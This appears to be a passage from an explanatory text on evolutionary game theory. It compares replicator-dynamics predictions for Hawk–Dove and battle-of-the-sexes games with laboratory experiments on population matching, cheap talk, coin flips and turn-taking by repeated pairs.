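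In ten periods, each participant played everyone else in the session. In the other ten, the software divided participants into two groups and matched each person only with members of the other group. The instructions described both schemes, but nobody learned which one was in use. Any difference in behaviour between the schemes therefore came from people adapting to the payoffs and choices they saw, without a visible role to coordinate on.

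The table gives the estimates for the end of a period. Even under one-population matching, random variation should produce a gap of about 21 percentage points between two arbitrary groups of six. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone earns the same.

| | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
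| **Share playing hawk** | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| **Gap between the groups' hawk shares** | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| **Total payoff, as a share of the maximum** | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The one-population predictions were almost exact. With two populations, the groups moved well apart but had not fully separated after two minutes. Separation raised total earnings, and most of the gain went to the hawkish group. Full separation would have paid one group five times as much as the other, so the conceding group had a strong reason to resist. In the running example the ratio is only 3 to 2, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.1. The conceding group may therefore resist less there, though this experiment can't confirm it.

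Many participants stuck mainly to one option, so the mixed state arose largely from a mix of people who usually played hawk and people who usually played dove, much as Nash's mass-action interpretation allows. At any moment, only about 60% of people in the one-population periods were using the option that paid more, compared with about 80% in the two-population periods. The one-population participants lost little, because the two options paid almost the same by then.

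The experiment also tested whether the starting point determines which group wins. The software assigned everyone a random choice at the start of each period, which sometimes put one group above the mixed equilibrium's hawk share and the other below it. The payoffs then pushed both groups directly towards one pure outcome. The groups returned to the previous period's outcome in 17 of 19 cases when the payoffs favoured it, but in only 9 of 20 when they favoured the opposite outcome.

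When both groups start on the same side of the mixed share, the replicator equations favour the group that starts with more hawks. The data showed no such effect. The groups returned to the previous outcome in 6 of the 8 cases where the equations predicted it, and in 10 of the 11 where they predicted the opposite. The numbers are small and people remembered the earlier periods, but the result is a reason for caution about using the exact basin boundary to predict what experienced players will do.

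### Testing the intermediate cases

Benndorf and colleagues used the same payoffs with 144 participants in Düsseldorf. In each of the six sessions, two groups of 12 played six periods of 210 seconds with different values of κ. With these payoffs the cutoffs are 1/2 and 2/3. The table compares the predicted gap between the groups' hawk shares with the observed gap over the last minute.

| Weight of encounters with the other group | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
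|---|---|---|
| **κ = 0, 0.2 or 0.4** | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| **κ = 0.6** | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
| **κ = 0.8** | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in one |
| **κ = 1** | 1 | 0.93 on average |

Moderate contact between the groups left behaviour mixed, as the theory implies. The middle case was much less reliable, and only half the sessions showed anything like it. At κ = 0.8, the two groups sometimes swapped roles several times before the end.

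With κ = 1, the groups separated much further than in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues. The periods were longer and the groups larger, and the screen plotted each group's average choice, which may have made the pattern easier to follow. The separation made payoffs very unequal. If 99% of one group and 6% of the other play hawk, the groups' average payoffs are about 14 and 3.

Most of the remaining deviations came from the dovish groups, where almost 20% still played hawk in several sessions. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some of these people were trying to move play towards the equilibrium that would favour them. Ordinary mistakes could also explain the pattern, since at a pure outcome a dove who switches loses only 3, while a hawk who switches loses 6. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game*, added noise to best replies.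 Their model implied both incomplete separation and too few hawks in the mixed cases, and they found both in their data. Resistance by a disadvantaged group would not explain the shortage of hawks in the mixed cases, where neither group is at a disadvantage.

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later extended the theory to every symmetric game with two options and found ten regions with different sets of stable outcomes. Their laboratory tests of 48 variants largely confirmed the theory but showed some systematic deviations.

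### Judging options from a few trials

The case for conventions in two populations assumes that the option with the higher average payoff spreads. But people with little experience may not know which option that is. Arigapudi and Heller (2025) showed in *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* that a mixed state can then be stable even with two populations. In their model, newcomers gradually replace existing players. Each newcomer tries each option k times, against a new opponent each time, and then permanently adopts the one that had the higher average payoff.

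The Hawk–Dove version of the running example shows how this works. A player who insists gets a payoff of 7 against a conceder and 0 against another insister, while a player who concedes gets 2 against an insister and 4 against another conceder. Suppose that k = 2, almost all row players insist and almost all column players concede.

A new row player usually gets 14 from two trials of insisting and 8 from two trials of conceding. If one trial of insisting meets a rare column player who also insists, the total for insisting falls to 7, and the newcomer decides to concede. A new column player usually gets 0 from insisting and 4 from conceding. If one trial of insisting meets a rare row player who concedes, the total for insisting rises to 7, and the newcomer decides to insist. Because each newcomer has two chances to meet a deviant while insisting, a small share of deviants on one side leads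 about twice that share of newcomers on the other side to deviate, so the deviations multiply and the convention collapses.

Unless they start at one of the two conventions, the populations end up with about 58% of each side insisting. Everyone then earns about 2.9 on average, which is more than the 2 column players earned at the convention but less than the 7 row players earned.

The result depends on the number of trials and on the payoff for double concession. With three trials of each option, insisting still earns more than conceding after one clash, 14 to 12, so the conventions are stable again and the mixed state is not. In the original running example, double concession pays 0. With two trials, a row player who suffers one clash then gets 3 from insisting and nothing from conceding, while a column player who has one success gets 3 from insisting and 4 from conceding. Neither switches,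 so the conventions survive. Adding 4 to every payoff against a conceder has no effect on the replicator equations, but under this rule it determines whether a convention can last.

In *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) examined 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes. The populations reached a pure outcome in about half of them and the symmetric mixed state in about 40%. These proportions depend on the choice of combinations, so they don't measure how often real groups reach either outcome.

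They also studied newcomers who know the payoffs, observe only a few opponents' choices, and choose the best reply to those choices. This rule led to pure outcomes in 90% of the combinations. The exceptions required both payoffs that strongly favoured one option and a mixture of small and large samples. In the running example, where conceding is the better reply once more than 60% of opponents insist, no mixture of sample sizes satisfies their condition for overturning both conventions.

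The laboratory results don't establish whether people learn in this way. Arigapudi and colleagues point out that the displays in both continuous-time experiments let participants see how well each option was doing against the whole opposing group. If people instead had to try each option twice, the payoffs in those experiments would make the pure outcomes unstable. A hawk that clashed once would earn 15 from two trials, compared with 18 from playing dove. Arigapudi and colleagues predict that play would often remain mixed if participants saw only their own opponent's behaviour. They give this as a reason why house buyers and sellers often both hold out for a better price and fail to agree.

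### Which model to use

The choice of model depends on who meets whom and what people can see when they meet. The table applies each model to the running example's payoffs, assuming that options with higher average payoffs spread.

| Situation | Suitable model | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Friends each want to meet near home, and nothing sets them apart | One population | 60% insist |
| Members of two professions meet only each other, and each person stays in one profession | Two populations | One profession insists and the other concedes |
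| People are sometimes the host and sometimes the guest, and both know who is which | One population with an instruction for each role | Everyone follows the same rule about whether hosts or guests insist |
| Villagers trade with neighbours and visitors and treat them alike | Coupled populations | Mixed if fewer than half of encounters are with visitors; the villages fully separate above 60% |

The choice also depends on whom people copy. The two-population equations assume that row players learn only from other row players. If they also copied column players who do well by insisting, the two groups would tend to become more alike, and with complete copying across groups the one-population equation would be the better approximation.

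None of these models suits very small groups. In Friedman's experiments, people in groups of fewer than six were much more willing to give up some of their own payoff for the group. A couple who play the same game every week can also take turns, which random matching rules out.

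## Comparing the model with pairs who play repeatedly

A couple who go out every week can remember whose favourite they saw last time. They can also talk before they choose, or toss a coin, but the replicator equations don't include any of this.

### Coins and turns

Luce and Raiffa's coin toss gives each player an average of 2.5 in the running example. Taking strict turns gives the same average over any two consecutive evenings. If the pair always go to the opera, their combined payoff is the same, but one player gets 3 and the other gets 2. At the mixed equilibrium, each player averages only 1.2.

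The coin is an example of a correlated equilibrium. To define one, imagine a mediator who draws a pair of choices at random, using probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only their own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by ignoring the instruction while the other obeys. Let p be the probability that the mediator sends both to the opera, q that both go to the movies, s that each goes to their own favourite and t that each goes to the other's. In the running example, the row player obeys if

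3p ≥ 2s and 2q ≥ 3t,

and the column player obeys if

2p ≥ 3t and 3q ≥ 2s.

A coin, whether fair or biased, satisfies all four conditions because s and t are zero. One that picks the opera 70% of the time gives the players expected payoffs of 2.7 and 2.3. Every Nash equilibrium also satisfies them. At the mixed equilibrium, p and q are each 6/25, s is 9/25 and t is 4/25, so all four conditions hold with equality.

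The shares x and y measure how much of each population goes to the opera, but not whether partners go on the same evening, so they can't describe couples who toss a coin to decide where to go. If thousands of couples each toss their own coin, about half of each population is at the opera on any evening, so x = y = 1/2. The equations assume that people meet at random, which would give them an average payoff of 1.25 instead of the 2.5 that these couples get.

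The model can include a coin flip that everybody sees if people copy what others do after heads and after tails separately. Each face then has its own equations and its own convention. If all starting states are equally likely, and independent for the two faces, the populations end up letting the coin decide in half of cases and always going to the same event in the other half. Zhao (2021), in *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory*, cites two studies from 2017 as evidence that signals from a third party can solve the coordination problem.

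Taking turns requires only memory. Once the pattern is established, a player who breaks it loses 2 or 3 that evening, and gains nothing later if the partner carries on as before. Getting started is harder, because the players must settle who goes first. In one theoretical solution, which Zhao traces to Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller's work of 1990, both players choose at random until they match, then take turns. With the mixed equilibrium probabilities in the running example, the first match would take about two evenings on average.

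### Strangers who meet once

At the running example's mixed equilibrium, players fail to match 52% of the time. In one-shot experiments, they fail up to 60% of the time, according to Romero and Zhang (2018) in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, citing Russell Cooper and colleagues (1994) and Paul Straub (1995). The higher figure need not contradict the theory, because the rate at the mixed equilibrium depends on the payoffs. If mismatches have a payoff of zero, the rate is 60% when a player's favourite event is worth about 2.6 times as much as the other, compared with 1.5 times in the running example.

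Guerci (2026), in *GT Behaviour*, used payoffs of 36 and 12. In the mixed equilibrium for these payoffs, players insist on their favourite 75% of the time and 62.5% of pairs fail to match. In the experiment, 75% of the 32 participants insisted and 10 of the 16 pairs, again 62.5%, failed to match. The exact agreement is partly luck, since a sample of 16 pairs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

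Talking first should help players coordinate, though perhaps less than one would expect. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes a model by Joseph Farrell in which both players announce at the same time where they intend to go. If they name the same place, they go there. If not, they announce again, and if they run out of rounds they play the mixed equilibrium. Nothing distinguishes the players, so each announces their own favourite with the same probability, z.

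With one round in the running example, a player who announces their favourite can expect 1.2 if the other player does the same, and gets 3 if the other concedes. A player who concedes gets 2 if the other insists and can expect 1.2 if both concede. The two announcements are equally good when

1.2z + 3(1 − z) = 2z + 1.2(1 − z),

which gives z = 9/13, or about 69%. Each player then expects 1.75, and they match 70% of the time instead of 48%. A second round raises the expected payoff to 1.96 and a third to almost 2, but no number of rounds takes it above 2. Players who know they will get another chance are more stubborn, and with three rounds ahead they open by announcing their favourite 96% of the time.

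Charness points out that if only one player can speak, the message should easily produce a match. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested this in a one-shot game in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*. One-way messages worked best. Two-way messages caused more conflict, but one round of them still helped, and three rounds helped more. Farrell's model ranks the treatments in the same order.

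When Guerci let both players in each pair send a message, nine of the 16 pairs matched instead of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Farrell's model implies a match rate of 49% with these payoffs, not far from the observed 56%. It also implies that players should announce their favourite in 90% of messages, but they did so in only 66%.

### Pairs who keep the same partner

Fixed pairs often learn to take turns on their own. *Learning to Alternate* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2018) cites Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's 2002 experiments as an example. Romero and Zhang report that players took turns in more than 80% of the repeated games studied in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2014).

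Other experiments produced less of it. In *Compromise and Coordination* (He and Wu, 2018), 21 pairs played 30 rounds with payoffs of 250 and 50. Arifovic and Ledyard had pairs play 40 rounds under four conditions, with 20 or 21 pairs in each. In two of the conditions, each player got 15 at their own favourite outcome and 9 at the other's. In the other two, the row player got 20 and 9, the column player got 17 and 10, and a mismatch paid 3. Some pairs saw both players' payoffs, while in others each player saw only their own.

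| Experiment | Alternated | Settled on one event | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He and Wu** | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| **Arifovic and Ledyard: same stakes, both players' payoffs known** | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| **Same stakes, only own payoffs known** | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| **Different stakes, both players' payoffs known** | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| **Different stakes, only own payoffs known** | 5% | 65% | 30% |

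The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Arifovic and Ledyard classified each pair by its last four rounds, so they counted a pair who switched events every five rounds as having settled on one. Something like this happened in 16% of their pairs. Even so, people who could see their partner's payoffs alternated more often. With the same stakes and both players' payoffs known, the pairs who alternated took about eight rounds on average to start doing so, while random choice would take two.

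Unequal stakes cause a different kind of disagreement, over whether to take strict turns or earn equal amounts. In Romero and Zhang's experiment, the row player got 10θ at their favourite event and the column player got 10 at theirs. The other player got 0, and each player lost 1 if they went to different events. When θ = 2, taking strict turns gives the row player an average of 10 and the column player 5. To earn equal amounts, the pair must go to the column player's favourite twice as often, which gives each 6.67. In one pair, the row player kept trying to alternate while the column player held out for equal earnings. Each averaged 4.5, less than either plan would have given them.

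In the games with unequal stakes, 23% of pairs ended up alternating, 18% equalised their earnings and 10% settled on one event. The rest settled on none of these. Each participant played five games, each with a new partner, and what a pair did depended partly on what its members had done with earlier partners. When θ rose from 1 to 5, 34% of the unequal games ended in alternation and 14% in equal earnings. When θ fell from 5 to 1, the figures were 12% and 22%. In the replicator equations, the past matters only through the current values of x and y, whereas these participants carried an idea of fairness from one game into the next.

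### Changing partners, and a compromise

He and Wu also tested a version that is closer to the replicator model. They put 60 participants into ten groups, each with three row players and three column players, and drew new pairs in every round. Only one group settled on a convention within the 30 rounds. Overall, 47% of pairs failed to match, compared with 72% at the mixed equilibrium for payoffs of 250 and 50. The participants did better than the equilibrium because they chose their favourite less often, 65% of the time instead of 83%.

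In other sessions, the players had a third option, which paid each of them 100 if both chose it. With changing partners, nine of 11 groups settled on this compromise, and the match rate rose from 53% to 75%. Average earnings barely changed, from 79 to 76. With fixed partners, nine of 20 pairs alternated and seven compromised. Their match rate stayed at 80%, but average earnings fell from 121 to 101 because the compromise paid each player 100 a round, while alternation would have paid an average of 150.

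He and Wu suggest that people compromised because it was simpler. Pairs took 6.4 rounds on average to start alternating and 3.9 to start compromising, but with so few pairs this difference is only weak evidence. Those who compromised were not significantly more averse to risk. The usual payoff-based criteria don't explain the choice either. Risk dominance doesn't favour the compromise, and tracing the equilibrium as noise vanishes selects it only if players are very averse to risk. The compromise stands out as the only outcome with equal payoffs, which may be why the groups settled on it.

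### Taking turns without rounds

In the Hawk–Dove population experiments, people could switch at any moment. The same freedom makes it harder for a fixed pair in the battle of the sexes to take turns, because they must agree on how long each turn lasts. Zhao studied this problem at the University of California, Santa Cruz, with 84 participants who each played 12 two-minute games, usually with a different partner each time. Some could switch whenever they liked, while others made one choice in each of 20 six-second rounds. A player's preferred event always paid 400, and the other event paid 280, 160 or 40.

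| Payoffs | Match rate at the mixed equilibrium | Observed with six-second rounds | Observed in continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **400 and 280** | 48% | 71% | 68% |
| **400 and 160** | 41% | 69% | 66% |
| **400 and 40** | 17% | 69% | 63% |

At the mixed equilibrium, matching becomes much rarer as the less favoured event loses value, but among the participants it barely changed. Nor did the matching rate differ significantly between rounds and continuous time, although pairs matched in different ways. Zhao counted a pair as alternating if, during the second half of a game, they matched at least 80% of the time and divided the time roughly equally between the events. With rounds, 53% of pairs alternated, and another 6% matched at least 80% of the time but spent much more time at one event. In continuous time, the figures were 24% and 23%.

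When the game was played in rounds, both players usually switched together, and 82% of moves away from one event led straight to the other. In continuous time this almost never happened. The player who was earning less typically switched first, so for a while each chose their own favourite, and then the partner followed. A quarter of these attempts failed, and the pair returned to the event they had left. In the last 30 seconds, players became less willing to stay at their partner's favourite.

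In an earlier experiment in the same dissertation, with 38 participants and one-minute games, continuous time did raise the match rate. With payoffs of 400 and 280, for example, it was 82%, compared with 60% in rounds. The length of the games may explain why the two experiments differ. In the two-minute games, the pairs who played in rounds also matched less often at first, but they caught up about a quarter of the way through and then did better. The one-minute games had only ten rounds, which left less time to catch up.

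### Letting whole plans replicate

An evolutionary model can include turn-taking if the strategies that spread are plans for a whole relationship. Suppose everyone keeps the same partner for a long time and follows one of three plans: always going to the opera, always going to the movies, or alternating between the opera on odd evenings and the movies on even ones. The table gives the partners' average payoffs per evening for each pair of plans.

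| | Column player: always Opera | Column player: always Movies | Column player: alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: always Opera** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1 |
| **Row player: always Movies** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 1, 1.5 |
| **Row player: alternate** | 1.5, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Alternation is now a strict equilibrium, because a player who abandons it while their partner keeps alternating drops from 2.5 to at most 1.5. Populations that start near it therefore move to it, as they do with the two conventions. If a third of each population starts with each plan, row players average 1.5 from always choosing Opera, 1 from always choosing Movies and 1.67 from alternating. Alternating is also best for column players, and under the replicator equations both populations converge to it. But alternators can't displace an established convention. For example, where everyone always goes to the opera,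 a row player who alternates gets 1.5 instead of 3.

He and Wu make a similar calculation for their game with a compromise. Two alternators average 150 each, two compromisers get 100 each, and if an alternator meets a compromiser both get nothing. Alternating is then the better plan if more than 40% of people alternate.

Allowing for repeated play complicates the model. Three plans require four equations instead of two, so the formula for the boundary between the basins no longer works. The list of plans is also arbitrary. Alternating on odd and even evenings relies on a shared calendar, and without one, people who start with the opera never match people who start with the movies. Plans that react to the partner make the list longer. Arifovic and Ledyard describe earlier models with 26 simple rules of this kind, which would need 50 replicator equations. Those models did produce alternation,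 but only after thousands of periods of practice. Some rules also produce the same behaviour once everyone alternates, such as one that would punish a missed turn and one that would forgive it. These rules then earn the same, so alternation is no longer a strict equilibrium and the equations can't select between them.

Arifovic and Ledyard tried a simpler model, in which selection takes place among the plans that one player remembers. Each simulated player has a collection of plans. After every round, the player works out what each plan would have earned against the partner's actual choices. A few plans then change at random, and the player builds a new collection by repeatedly drawing two plans and keeping a copy of the better one.

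In a simulation of 2,500 pairs with payoffs of 15 and 9, 96% of pairs settled on one event and none alternated when plans covered only one round. When plans could cover two rounds, 5% alternated. Longer plans mostly made pairs less likely to settle on anything. With a maximum of four rounds, 62% settled on nothing and 1% alternated.

With the unequal payoffs and a maximum of two rounds, 64% of simulated pairs settled on one event, 6% alternated and 30% did neither. People who knew only their own payoffs behaved almost exactly the same way. But when people knew both players' payoffs, 40% of pairs alternated, which the model couldn't account for. Arifovic and Ledyard therefore let some simulated players begin with the idea of alternating. With equal stakes, one such player and an ordinary partner ended up alternating 91% of the time. Two such players did so only 61% of the time, because both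 opened with their own favourite and then kept choosing different events.

If 15% of simulated players start with the idea of taking turns, the model comes close to the human results when stakes are equal and people know only their own payoffs. It fits less well when people know both players' payoffs. The better fit also depends on assuming that some players already have the idea, while the model was supposed to explain how players come up with it.

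### A failure, or the wrong subject?

With Opera and Movies as the only strategies, the replicator equations predict that almost every pair will settle on one event. In several of these experiments, more pairs alternated between the events than settled on one, so one could conclude that the equations are wrong about couples.

The obvious defence of the model is that its equations describe populations rather than couples. Nash's mass-action argument and the models of imitation both assume that partners are drawn at random from large groups. *Behavioral Economics*, a set of lecture slides, includes the unit of analysis among the differences between evolutionary and traditional game theory, since the evolutionary approach analyses the population rather than the individual.

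This defence works for imitation, but Börgers and Sarin also derived the equations for a single pair who learn by reinforcement. Arifovic and Ledyard note that standard reinforcement models end at one of the two pure equilibria without ever alternating. This prediction is roughly right for people who knew only their own payoffs and had different stakes, since 65% of those pairs settled on one event and 5% alternated. It is much less accurate for people who knew both players' payoffs and could work out what taking turns would achieve.

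The group experiments don't fully support the population reading either. He and Wu's random matching is close to what the equations assume, yet nine of the ten groups had not settled on a convention after 30 rounds. One possible explanation is that three players on each side is far from an infinite population. Another is that 30 rounds may be too few. Participants also saw only their own partner's choice, whereas in the Hawk–Dove experiments where two groups did move apart, people could see the other group's average behaviour. Running He and Wu's design with larger groups and several hundred rounds would show whether these explanations hold.
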